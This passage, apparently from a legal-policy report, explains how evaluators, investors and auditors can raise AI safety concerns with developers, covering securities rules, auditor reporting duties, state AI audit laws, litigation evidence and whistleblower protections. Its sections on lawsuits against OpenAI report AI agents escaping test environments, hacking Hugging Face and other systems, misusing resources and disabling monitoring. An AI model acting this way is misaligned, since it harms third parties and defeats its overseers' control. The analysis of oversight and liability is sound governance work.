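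These channels change when the developer goes public. Regulation FD counts every director as a senior official, so a director who tells her own fund about a delay may be making a disclosure on the company's behalf. If telling the fund breaches her duty to the company, the legal issue is that breach rather than Regulation FD. An express confidentiality agreement between the company and the fund resolves the Regulation FD issue, but the fund then can't freely trade its shares whenever the director brings back material information.

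### Shareholder proposals and the votes to pass them

An investor who can't resolve a concern privately can submit a shareholder proposal, which asks all shareholders to vote on a request, for instance that the company publish its safety incidents. This makes the concern public, but the prospect of a vote can still help in private talks, because the investor can offer to withdraw the proposal if the company agrees to act. A fund that owns more than 5% of the company's shares would have to be careful about making that offer, since it could look like pressure for a specific measure.

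Companies can leave some shareholder proposals off the ballot, and they used to ask SEC staff to confirm that the agency would not object. JD Supra's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities* reports that this review remained paused for lack of resources, and that the SEC planned to propose changes to Rule 14a-8, which governs the proposals. CHRO Association's *SEC’s proxy overhaul comes in waves* describes the SEC as almost entirely out of the process. If a developer excludes a shareholder's safety proposal, the shareholder is therefore less likely to get help from the SEC and may have to go to court.

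At Anthropic, the co-founders hold a majority of the votes, so they could defeat a proposal that every other shareholder supported. A large minority vote might embarrass the company, but a private letter could accomplish more if it reached the right people. A trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors through a separate share, and an investor ignored by management can write to those four. Their replies, like the chief financial officer's, would have to comply with Regulation FD.

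## When auditors must report a concern upward

Evaluators, researchers and investors can mostly decide for themselves whether to warn a developer, but US securities law requires the accountants who audit a listed developer's financial statements to tell the company if they come across a possible illegal act. In the worst cases, the matter must also reach the SEC within days.

AI auditors, who check whether a developer's safety practices match its promises or the law, have no comparable duty. In 2026, Illinois and California passed three laws on AI auditors' work, but none requires an auditor to report a finding to a regulator.

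### Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act

Section 10A applies to companies that file audited accounts with the SEC. It therefore covers Anthropic, which listed on Nasdaq in November 2026, but not OpenAI while it stays private. Under the U.S. Code's *Audit requirements*, auditors must use procedures designed to give reasonable assurance of detecting illegal acts that directly and materially affect the figures in the accounts, such as tax fraud. They don't have to look for breaches of AI safety law, but they must respond if they find signs of one, because an "illegal act" is a breach of any law or binding regulation.

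The response has up to five steps:

1. The accountants decide whether an illegal act is likely to have occurred and, if so, how it could affect the accounts, including through fines and damages. They must do this even if the act seems too small to matter financially.
2. They tell the appropriate level of management as soon as practicable, and make sure that the audit committee (the directors who oversee the accounts) knows enough about it. They can skip this step only if the act is clearly inconsequential.
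3. They report directly to the full board if three conditions hold, which Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Audit Requirements* sets out. The act has a material effect on the financial statements, neither management nor the board has put it right in time, and the failure is likely to justify a non-standard audit report or the accountants' resignation.
4. The company notifies the SEC within one business day of the board's receiving that report, and gives the accountants a copy of the notice, according to the text in Justia's *2019 US Code* (2019).
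5. If the copy doesn't arrive in time, the accountants must resign or send the SEC their own report within one more business day. Accountants who resign must still send the report.

Very few cases reach the SEC. PolicyRisk's *SEC Reinstates Rule for Reporting Ignored Corporate Illegalities* gives the SEC's estimate of the added reporting burden as five hours a year for all companies combined. The low number could mean boards usually fix problems once their accountants insist, or that accountants rarely insist. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because the SEC keeps the notices and reports confidential as investigative records. They can learn of an accountant's resignation, because a listed company must announce it within four business days.

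### The bar on private lawsuits

Accountants might fear being sued by a client they accuse of breaking the law, so Section 10A bars private lawsuits against an accounting firm over "any finding, conclusion, or statement" in a report it makes under the last two steps. If a firm mistakenly tells the SEC that a developer concealed an illegal act, the developer can't sue the firm for defamation over that report.

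The bar is narrow. The SEC can still act against the firm, including by fining it for wilfully failing to send a required report. The bar also doesn't cover the audit itself, so investors who lost money because the accountants overlooked a fraud can still try to sue. It doesn't mention what the accountants tell management or the audit committee earlier, although a statement made privately to the client is already a weak basis for a defamation claim.

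The EU's Audit Regulation takes a similar approach for listed companies. Auditors who suspect irregularities ask the company to investigate, and they go to the authorities if it doesn't. A report made to the authorities in good faith does not breach any contractual or legal duty of confidentiality.

### When an AI safety failure reaches the accountants

Section 10A requires accountants to report illegal acts, not dangerous decisions in general. If a developer recklessly releases a model that it knows will help amateurs with biology, but no law forbids the release, section 10A does not require its accountants to report it.

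Breaking a published safety promise may be illegal, however, because some states now give these promises legal force. According to the summary of existing law in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), California requires large frontier developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish. Illinois will require the same from 2028. A developer that promised to test every model for hacking ability and skipped the test may therefore have committed an illegal act. If its accountants learned of the skipped test, they would have to report it to management and the audit committee unless it was clearly inconsequential.

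The concern would probably stop there, because the accountants can go to the full board under section 10A only if the matter has a material effect on the financial statements. The maximum penalty in Illinois is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a developer that just meets the law's revenue threshold of $500 million, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the largest developers it is a far smaller share. A lawsuit from thousands of people whose data a model had stolen could be material, as could an illegally misleading statement that had won the company a large contract.

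An extremely dangerous safety failure may have no effect on a developer's accounts until it causes a disaster. Section 10A is therefore more useful when a developer is hiding the cost of an accident than when it is about to cause one.

Accountants must also learn of the failure before they can report it. They read board minutes and ask the company's lawyers about claims against it, but they have little reason to check the logs of an AI monitoring system. SEC rules forbid directors and officers from misleading them, which helps once they know what to ask. The developer can answer candidly because Regulation FD exempts what a company tells its accountants in confidence from its public disclosure requirement.

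### Three state laws on AI auditors

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) write in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois's SB 315 goes significantly further than the California and New York laws because it requires developers to hire an independent auditor every year. California's two new laws regulate auditors without requiring any developer to hire one. The table compares the enacted texts, which appear in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, CalMatters' page on AB 1405 and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

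| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rule | Large frontier developers must have a yearly compliance audit | AI auditors must register with the state | The state may designate expert auditors, whom nobody has to hire |
| Start | In force January 1, 2027; audits from January 1, 2028 | January 1, 2029 | State must set criteria by January 1, 2028 |
| Access | All materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents | No right of access; auditor must report gaps | Silent |
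| Confidentiality | Developer may require it, and may restrict notes and copies | Silent on audit findings | Silent on audit findings |
| Independence | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other; fee can't depend on results | No interest that would impair objectivity; no auditing of one's own work | State must consider independence from the developer; fee can't depend on results |
| Retaliation | Protects the developer's safety staff, not the auditor | Protects the auditor's staff from the auditor | Silent |
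| Auditor's liability | Silent | Removal from the registry and referral to the attorney general | Possible loss of designation |
| Who gets the findings | Developer, then the public and two state bodies in redacted form | Developer | Silent |

### What an Illinois auditor can see and report

The Illinois act gives auditors a broad right to "all materials reasonably necessary", but it does not expressly entitle them to interview staff or run the model. An auditor who finds a strange entry in a log may therefore need a clause in her contract before she can ask the engineer about it.

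The required audit also covers only the act's section on safety frameworks and transparency. A separate section requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. A developer that missed this deadline could argue that the failure and any records of it were outside the audit. The auditor could reply that the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to such incidents, so she needs to check whether the developer did so.

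A developer can require an auditor to do all her reading on its premises and forbid her to take notes or copies, but she would then find it hard to defend her conclusions a year later. Charnock and colleagues list less drastic precautions from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically and logs of every file a visitor opens. From 2029, a ban on copies could also conflict with California's AB 1405, which requires registered auditors to keep the documentation behind their results for at least ten years. Before starting, an auditor doing one audit for both states should settle who will keep the records.

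The auditor gives her report to the developer. The report must describe and explain any material deviations from the act's requirements and recommend improvements, and the lead auditor must sign it. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer may redact trade secrets and information whose release would endanger security or public safety, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why.

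The attorney general and the agency can ask for access to the report, but the act lets the developer make the same redactions for them. The act also exempts unredacted audit reports held by either office from public records requests, so legislators evidently expected the state to have some, but it does not explain how the state would get them. Anthropic has voluntarily given METR the right to dispute redactions publicly, but the act gives auditors no such right.

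The act does not stop a developer from replacing an auditor whose report it disliked. Its bar on retaliation does not cover outside auditors because it protects "covered employees", meaning the developer's own staff who handle the risk of critical safety incidents.

According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), only the attorney general can enforce the law, and the penalties fall on developers. An auditor who signs a careless report does not face these penalties.

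### What California's two laws add

AB 1405 applies to audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. That probably includes checking whether a developer follows its California safety framework, but not measuring how well a model can hack, so many of the evaluators who now test frontier models may never have to register.

A registered auditor must tell the developer how to fix each deficiency, where appropriate, and list any material gaps in the evidence or access she received. She can't force the developer to show her the committee's minutes, but she has some leverage because she can report that it refused. However, she is required to report only to the developer, which has no duty under AB 1405 to publish what she wrote.

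Earlier drafts would have restricted auditors from disclosing confidential information, with exceptions. Legislators removed that restriction, so disclosure now depends on the auditor's contract with the developer. The removal does not give auditors a right to disclose, because the developer can include a contract clause stricter than the one in the drafts.

The state will also let members of the public report misconduct by registered auditors. An engineer who knows an auditor ignored his evidence could use this channel, but so could an executive annoyed by an honest report. The auditor gets written notice and a chance to fix or contest the problem before the state removes her from the registry.

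SB 813 creates a higher status for auditors, called an independent verification organization. Organizations with this status will report every year on their methods, funding and governance, but the law doesn't require them to report their findings about any developer. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis, an earlier version of the bill included "advanced safety standards" for AI systems that substantially exceeded the legal minimum, but the enacted law does not include them.

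### Assurance levels and a pilot

State law does not yet settle how deep an AI audit should go. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, proposed four AI Assurance Levels in Brundage and colleagues' paper *Frontier AI Auditing*. They range from time-limited audits of a particular system to continuous checking designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. A reader who knows the level can tell how much to trust a clean result, since an auditor who spent two weeks reading documents the company chose would probably miss a deliberate lie.

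The scale measures confidence in the result. Charnock and colleagues have a separate three-level scale for access. At the lowest level, an evaluator can only send prompts and read the output, and has minimal information about the model. At the highest, she can examine the model's internal workings, retrain it and see comprehensive information about how the company built it.

In the summer of 2026, AVERI tested one way to give access without exposing secrets, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* describes the test. AVERI encrypted test questions to hide them from Google, and Google encrypted the model weights to hide them from AVERI. Both went into a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that runs only code both sides have approved. AVERI then decrypted and graded the answers and gave Google a confidential report. It published no safety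 score, so if the model did badly, only Google was warned.

The separation was not perfect, because some of Google's code remained closed to inspection, which AVERI knew and accepted, and Google's own services verified the enclave. The model was also one of Google's smallest and fitted on a single chip. Encryption added less than 5% to the computing cost, and most of the effort went into legal agreements and code review. If that holds for larger models, legal work may be a bigger obstacle to secure audits than engineering.

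The pilot tested a model's answers. An auditor working under the Illinois act would also have to check whether staff followed the company's rules, which an enclave can't show. Apollo Research has proposed process reviews that would come closer to this for training. According to MINT Lab, the reviews would examine each change a developer made during a training run, what staff had seen beforehand and what they did about it.

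### Should AI auditors be immune from lawsuits?

None of the three laws protects an AI auditor from being sued. The Illinois act creates no private right to sue over violations, but it preserves existing remedies. A developer can still sue its auditor for breach of contract, and a person harmed by a model could try a negligence claim.

A developer may sue an auditor over a report that is too harsh, and an injured person may sue over one that is too lenient. Even a weak lawsuit could ruin a nonprofit with ten employees, so a sensible auditor writes vaguely. She might report that "certain matters warrant management's attention" when she means that the company skipped a test it had promised to run. Immunity would let her say plainly that the company skipped the test. Congress has already accepted this reasoning for accountants who report to the SEC.

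But the threat of a lawsuit also gives auditors a reason to be careful. A careless report that finds no problems is worse than no report if people rely on it, and California's SB 813 gives them a reason to. When someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so a developer could show the jury its audit. If the auditor were immune from lawsuits, the injured person would have to overcome a bad audit in court and could recover nothing from the firm that wrote it.

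Auditors in California already have some protection from lawsuits. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), the state's supreme court held that investors generally can't sue a company's accountants for ordinary negligence, although the people an audit report was specifically meant for may be able to sue over careless misstatements in it. The case concerned financial losses, and a court might well be stricter with an AI auditor if someone were physically injured.

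Legislators could copy the narrowness of section 10A and protect only good-faith adverse findings that an auditor sends to the developer's board or a regulator. The auditor could then report a problem without fear of being sued, but would remain liable for what she failed to check. The protection shouldn't cover a statement that she found no problems, since a careless auditor would say the same. Protecting only adverse findings would give auditors a reason to exaggerate when in doubt, and a wrongly accused developer would have little remedy, so it should at least get to comment on the draft. Auditors seem unlikely to send many exaggerated reports, though, given how few accountants send reports to the SEC despite their immunity.

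Immunity would not help an auditor who fears losing next year's contract. Brundage has suggested pooled industry funding, or a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select". AVERI took no payment for the Gemini test and refuses cash from frontier AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models. If a developer can still choose a gentler auditor, that will probably affect auditors' candour more than defamation law does.

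### The two auditors in the hypothetical case

The developer's accountants will probably never see the engineer's log entry about Monday's break-in. They might hear of the break-in if the logistics company claims damages or a director mentions it, and they would then have to ask whether anyone broke the law. Ignoring the rule about reporting to the board committee was probably illegal if that rule is part of the safety framework that California requires the developer to follow. If it appears only in an internal policy, ignoring it was bad practice, and the accountants would have to look elsewhere for an illegal act.

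The auditors may find a clearer violation in the chief financial officer's telephone call. He almost certainly broke Regulation FD by telling a fund manager about an unannounced three-month delay. The auditors would have to tell management, but they should tell the chief executive or the general counsel, because the chief financial officer can't sensibly handle a complaint about himself. They would also make sure that the audit committee knew.

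The matter would probably end there. The delay will reduce future revenue, but it doesn't usually change the figures for a year that has already ended, and a fine for one call is unlikely to be material. But suppose the stolen file held millions of customer records, the developer faces a very large claim, and the board refuses to record or disclose it. If the accountants conclude that the refusal is illegal and would justify a non-standard audit report, they must report to the full board. If they do so on a Thursday, the developer has until Friday to notify the SEC. If the accountants have no copy of the notice by the end of Friday, they must get their own report to the SEC on Monday, whether or not they resign.

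The AI auditor has read the entry and the committee's minutes, so she knows much more about the safety failure, but nobody has told her what to do with that knowledge. The Illinois audit requirement hasn't started, so only her contract could require her to report it. She should first check whether the policy covers tests run by outsiders, since the engineer may honestly have thought it didn't. She should also ask for every other entry his team has closed as a set-up fault. One missed report may be a mistake, but a dozen would mean the committee isn't getting the information it was set up to receive.

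She should then write to her contact at the developer without waiting for the final report, because the announced release is only four weeks away. If he does nothing, she can write to the board committee. Her confidentiality clause shouldn't prevent that, since the directors are part of the client, but the developer could object if her contract names one contact for all findings. She would be safer with a clause that lets her go to the committee directly.

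If the same thing happened in 2028, the developer would have to publish her account of any material deviation, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving her annual report. The act sets no earlier deadline for a model that is about to launch. She would still need to send the private warning first.

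## How a private warning can be used in court

A developer that has received a private warning will find it hard to claim later that it didn't know about the danger. If the danger later hurts someone, that person's lawyers will want the warning, the date it arrived and everything the developer's staff wrote about it. The sender may also face claims from someone who considers the warning false, or from victims who think more people should have received it.

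### What a warning proves

To win a negligence case, an injured person must show, among other things, that the developer could have foreseen the harm. She doesn't have to prove that the developer knew of the danger, only that it should have known. But a dated message describing the fault to the developer will persuade a jury more easily than an expert's opinion about what a careful company would have noticed.

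A private warning can be useful in court even if nobody can prove it was accurate. Courts generally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside court that a party uses to prove that what it asserts is true. A lawyer can avoid that rule by using the warning only to show that someone had warned the developer. Proving that the fault existed requires other evidence, such as logs or testimony, so a researcher who sends a flaw report may have to testify about it years later.

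Warnings matter even more to punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant. In California, the injured person needs clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Malice includes despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety. If the defendant is a company, an officer, director or managing agent must have taken part in the misconduct or approved it. An unread warning in a support inbox might help prove negligence, but one that the chief executive read and set aside could also support punitive damages. In the Ford Pinto case, a state appeals court in 1981 upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages after evidence that Ford's managers knew from crash tests how vulnerable the car's fuel system was. A woman who says ChatGPT fed her stalker's delusions is seeking punitive damages from OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing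 Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*.

Securities fraud requires proof that the company deceived investors intentionally or recklessly. In 2018, Google's staff wrote a memo about a bug that had exposed users' private data, and warned that disclosing the bug would attract regulators' attention. Google's parent, Alphabet, then told investors that the risks to its business had not materially changed. In 2021, the Ninth Circuit let shareholders sue over that statement, partly because they alleged that the chief executive had read the memo. Alphabet later settled for $350 million. A listed AI developer would have a similar problem if an evaluator told its management that a model had escaped from a test, and the company then told investors only that a model might escape.

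Suppose the nonprofit in the hypothetical case telephones the developer on Tuesday, nobody tells the logistics company, and a stranger uses the exposed password on Friday to steal more customer records. The call shows that the developer knew about the password three days before the second theft. The engineer who logged the first break-in is probably too junior for his knowledge to support punitive damages, but the chief financial officer is senior enough. If the officer had already told the fund manager that a model got out of a test, the manager's note of their conversation could be some of the victims' best evidence.

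### Why ignoring a warning is worse

Developers have some reason to fear written warnings. A large company may receive hundreds, many of them wrong, and after an accident the correct one will seem as if it should have stood out. An engineer's careless reply, such as "we all know this is broken", can do more damage in court than the warning itself. So lawyers may prefer that outsiders raise concerns by phone.

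A developer gains little protection by refusing to receive warnings. The sender keeps a copy, and a jury can still decide that the developer should have known. If managers strongly suspect something and deliberately avoid confirming it, a court may treat them as having known it. Both people on a telephone call can also testify about it, and they may remember it differently.

A sensible written response to a warning can be the developer's best defence. Negligence law doesn't require the developer to act on every warning, so it can defend itself by showing that staff tested the claim, measured how often the fault appeared and had a reason for their decision. OpenAI's published explanation of why it rejected some assessors' advice about gpt-oss is that kind of record.

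The law of evidence also encourages repairs. If a developer fixes a fault after someone is hurt, the victim generally can't use the fix to prove that the developer was negligent. California doesn't apply this rule to strict product liability claims, which don't depend on carelessness, but a developer that leaves the fault in place still risks injuring more people.

### How opponents obtain the warning

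In discovery, the stage before trial when each side in a lawsuit obtains evidence, lawyers can demand documents from the other side, question witnesses under oath and subpoena outsiders, including evaluators. An NDA doesn't excuse an evaluator from obeying a subpoena, but a judge may issue a protective order that lets the victim's lawyers read the warning without making it public.

States can demand documents before they sue. In August 2026, the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) ordered OpenAI to produce records about the July intrusion under a state statute. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that fifteen states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the Hugging Face attack.

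A company must keep relevant records once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, even if nobody has asked it to. If it deletes messages to keep them from the other side, a federal judge can tell the jury to presume the messages hurt the company's case. Evaluators who expect a lawsuit may have the same duty, so they should turn off disappearing messages.

Shareholders have a harder time using a private warning in court. In most federal securities fraud suits, discovery can't begin until the judge has decided whether the complaint is strong enough to proceed. So before shareholders can demand documents, they need evidence of what management knew. Alphabet's shareholders had that evidence because *The Wall Street Journal* had reported on the memo. If a private warning never leaks, the investors who most need it as evidence may not be able to use it.

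### When lawyers can keep a report private

Attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications in which it seeks or receives legal advice. It can also cover communications with an outside expert whose help the lawyer needs to give that advice. A separate rule protects work product, meaning material that a party or its lawyers prepare because they expect litigation. A court can still order the release of factual work product if the other side badly needs it.

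An outsider's unsolicited warning isn't privileged, and forwarding it to the general counsel doesn't make it so, although the general counsel's advice on how to respond usually is privileged. Privilege doesn't protect the underlying facts. If a model reached the internet, the developer can't conceal that fact by having an engineer describe the event to a lawyer.

Companies sometimes have lawyers hire the experts who investigate an incident. After Capital One's 2019 data breach, its law firm engaged the security company Mandiant, which already had a contract with the bank for much the same work. Capital One first paid from a business budget and gave Mandiant's report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountants. In 2020, a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over the report because the bank would have commissioned a similar one even without the threat of a lawsuit. After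 its 2013 breach, however, Target ran one investigation for business purposes and another for its lawyers, and a court let it withhold most of the lawyers' material.

A developer probably can't make routine pre-release testing privileged by having a law firm sign the contract, because the developer would run those tests anyway. An inquiry that lawyers direct after a serious incident is much more likely to be privileged.

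A developer can lose the privilege by sharing the document. The Ninth Circuit doesn't let a company show privileged material to the government and then withhold it from private plaintiffs. This risk gives Anthropic a sound reason to keep legally privileged information from METR, because injured people might be able to demand whatever METR had seen. A company also usually can't rely on a report's favourable conclusion in court and hide the rest. An evaluator who receives an offer through a law firm should ask before accepting whether the lawyers will control what she publishes.

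### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. He claims OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and created a public nuisance. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that he wants court-ordered changes, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. No court has ruled on the allegations.

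OpenAI's knowledge matters even though Bonta isn't suing for negligence or punitive damages. He can win under the Unfair Competition Law without proving that OpenAI meant to mislead anyone, but a judge setting the penalty must consider whether any violation was wilful. The nuisance claim may depend on what OpenAI knew, because in a 2017 case about lead paint, a California appeals court held that manufacturers were liable for promoting the paint only if they had actually known of the hazard.

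The California Attorney General's Office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and that in the weeks before the attack it "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. Ignoring the signs is the more serious accusation because it means the company knew about them, whereas it may have missed them only through carelessness. Bonta made the more serious accusation in a newsletter, writing that OpenAI "disregarded red flags", as quoted in Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*.

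Most of the evidence in the complaint's opening paragraphs comes from OpenAI. The state cites the company's nearly ten years of public warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, its assurances about secure test environments, and its admission that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state relies on OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company could disable its monitoring.

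Those opening paragraphs cite no private warning from an evaluator. They quote current and former employees on the general risk of losing control of AI, but that passage doesn't mention the test environment. Hugging Face is the only outsider they say alerted OpenAI, and it did so after the attack had begun. The warnings that Irregular and UK AISI sent on July 29 and August 3 also came too late to show what OpenAI knew before the attack, although they could matter in a dispute over later incidents.

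Florida relies more directly on warnings in its June 1 suit over ChatGPT's alleged harm to users. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the Florida Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI and Sam Altman of ignoring internal and external safety warnings. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the claims include negligence and product liability. Florida still has to prove that OpenAI received those warnings and that they concerned the harms in the case.

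OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that since the attack the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and correct its models' behaviour, including by publishing technical and independent reports. According to Myrow, OpenAI says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times and has found no other incident as severe. The state cites an OpenAI agent's break-in at an Australian government health statistics portal in June.

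The two sides also disagree about what OpenAI has handed over. The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI denies stonewalling. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that discovery could produce a fuller account of what happened. The state could, for instance, ask for the 61-page report on OpenAI's agent monitoring that METR and Redwood privately gave the company. If the case settles before trial, the public may never see such documents.

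OpenAI's own disclosures supplied much of the state's case, so other developers may conclude that they should disclose less. But the state also accuses OpenAI of withholding information, and a developer that disclosed less could face that accusation instead.

### When the sender may face a defamation claim

A developer can't normally sue for defamation over a false warning that only it received. But a private warning can damage someone else's reputation. If the AI auditor in the hypothetical case writes to the board committee that an engineer has been hiding break-ins, she has told the directors something damaging about him. A testing firm could have the same complaint if an outsider blames it for a badly configured environment.

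A qualified privilege protects many such statements. In California, it covers a statement made without malice to a person with an interest in the subject, if the speaker shares that interest or the recipient asked for the information. The auditor and the committee clearly share an interest in whether staff report incidents. The privilege would protect her even if she had made a careless mistake, but not if she wrote out of ill will towards the engineer or had no reasonable grounds for believing what she wrote.

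She could also lose this protection by telling people who have no such interest. Another developer that uses the same testing firm probably has one, but the readers of a public mailing list generally don't. She should be able to explain why each recipient needed the warning. She should also describe what she saw, because "The log shows twelve break-ins closed as set-up faults" is easier to defend than "he covered up twelve break-ins".

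California also lets defendants seek early dismissal of lawsuits over speech on public issues, but commercial evaluators can't count on this. In *FilmOn v. DoubleVerify* (2019), the state's supreme court refused that protection to a company that had sold advertisers confidential reports identifying websites that carried pirated or adult material. In England, a company suing for defamation must show that the statement caused or is likely to cause it serious financial loss, which would be difficult if only three people had read the warning.

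### What evaluators owe to people later harmed

Someone harmed by a model might sue the evaluator who failed to find the danger. The claim could be negligent undertaking, which Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes among its claims against OpenAI. A person who performs a service for someone else, paid or not, may owe a duty of care to third parties if she should recognise that the service is necessary to protect them. She can be liable for physical harm if her carelessness increased the danger, if she took over a duty that her client owed the victims, or if someone relied on her work.

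Liability depends heavily on the scope of the work. In *Artiglio v. Corning* (1998), women with silicone breast implants sued Dow Chemical, which had researched silicone's safety for the implants' manufacturer. California's supreme court rejected the claim because Dow Chemical had not undertaken to make the implants safe. An evaluator who spends three days on hacking tests and reports their limits could argue that she never undertook to check the model's medical advice.

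Public endorsements are riskier than private warnings. In 1969, a California appeals court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* because the shoes carried the magazine's seal of approval. An evaluator who certifies a model as safe similarly invites users to rely on that judgement.

An evaluator who finds a danger and tells only the developer usually has no further duty to strangers, because American law doesn't generally require people to warn others about a danger someone else created. The best-known exception, from *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), requires therapists to take reasonable steps to protect a person a patient seriously threatens. An evaluator has no such relationship with a developer, and usually can't identify the people a widely used model might hurt. If her own test caused the harm, as the nonprofit's did, she can't rely on the general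 rule.

An evaluator who has privately reported a serious danger also has to be careful about what she lets the developer publish. In *Randi W. v. Muroc* (1997), school officials had written glowing recommendations for a colleague without mentioning that students had accused him of sexual misconduct. California's supreme court held that a student he allegedly molested at his next school could sue them. The officials were free to decline to comment, but not to give misleading praise that created a foreseeable risk of physical injury. The evaluator is therefore much safer giving no public assessment than approving a favourable paragraph that leaves the danger out.

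### Two laws that protect safety reports

In December 1974, a TWA flight approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration responded by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA has run it since 1976 because pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences.

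Hospitals worried instead that patients' lawyers would obtain their candid studies of medical errors. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets hospitals send these studies to patient safety organisations, which analyse errors from many hospitals. The act protects this material as "patient safety work product".

| | Patient safety work product | Aviation Safety Reporting System |
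|---|---|---|
| What the law protects | Reports and analyses prepared for a patient safety organisation, which courts generally can't order anyone to produce | The reporter's identity; the FAA also waives fines and suspensions for many unintentional violations reported within 10 days |
| What it does not protect | Medical and billing records, and information the hospital keeps separately or for other purposes | Accidents, crimes and deliberate violations; other evidence in private lawsuits |
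| Who learns from the reports | Mainly the organisation and participating hospitals | Anyone, through a public database without names |

Pilots, controllers and others have sent NASA more than two million reports, which is strong evidence that people will describe their own mistakes if they trust the recipient. It is harder to show how many accidents the reports prevented. Flying has become much safer since the 1970s, but aircraft, training and collision warnings have also improved. NASA also cautions that voluntary reports can't be used to measure how common a problem is.

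In 2019, the health department's inspector general found that 59% of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation. Of those hospitals, 80% said the organisation's feedback had helped prevent harm. These are the hospitals' own opinions, so they don't establish that fewer patients were hurt. Hospitals and patients have also disputed what the act covers. In 2017, Florida's supreme court held that a hospital couldn't use the act to withhold incident records that state law required it to keep.

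### Would a similar law suit AI?

A law modelled on the hospital act would let a developer ask for a blunt written report and pass it to every engineer who needed it without creating evidence for a future lawsuit. Developers would have less reason to ask outsiders to phone instead of write, and could share their analyses with competitors more freely.

It would also take away much of the evidence that an injured person needs. A patient can still get her medical records, which show much of what the hospital did. A person whose data an AI agent stole has no comparable records, because the developer or evaluator holds the logs. If the law treated those logs as part of a protected safety report, she might never learn which model had entered the system. If the law protected the warning itself, she couldn't use it to prove what the developer knew, and the developer would have less to lose by ignoring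 the warning.

The aviation system is a better model because it mainly protects the person who reports. An AI version could require every developer to offer a safe harbor to people who promptly report faults, while leaving their warnings available to courts. Legislators could separately protect a developer's later analysis of what went wrong, but only if the developer kept the original logs and every outside warning and produced them in discovery.

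Reports would be harder to anonymise than in aviation. Thousands of pilots fly similar routes, but only a few organisations test unreleased models, so a report without names may still identify both the evaluator and the developer to anyone who follows the field. A public database might have to delay such reports until after the model's release, but people who could fix the fault would need to see them immediately.

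## Taking a concern to government when the developer does not act

If a developer does not act on an outsider's private warning, the outsider can take it to government, which may be able to make the developer act. Most whistleblower laws grew out of employment law and protect people's jobs, but evaluators, investors and independent researchers usually have no job at the developer to lose. They worry more about being sued over confidential information and, in an evaluator's case, about losing access to the next model.

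These laws matter most to people who got their information from the developer. The independent researcher in the hypothetical case hardly needs them, since she has no secrets to reveal and has signed no NDA. She can tell any regulator what a public model did on her own computer.

### Immunity for telling officials and lawyers a trade secret

Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, an individual is not liable under any federal or state trade secret law for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, if she does so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law (U.S. Code, *Theft of trade secrets*, 2023). She can also include the secret in a court document that she files under seal.

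An evaluator only has to suspect a violation, so she shouldn't lose the immunity over an honest mistake about the law. She can also show her evidence to a lawyer before deciding whether to report anything, which may be the most useful part of the act if she isn't sure.

The protection for telling an official or one's own lawyer does not extend to telling a journalist or another AI company, even one whose models have the same fault. This limit makes some sense, because an official can investigate a secret without spreading it, whereas a newspaper could publish it and a competitor could use it. The developer could sue someone who gave a trade secret to either. A prosecution would be unlikely, since the ordinary federal crime of trade secret theft requires an intent to provide an economic benefit to someone other than the owner.

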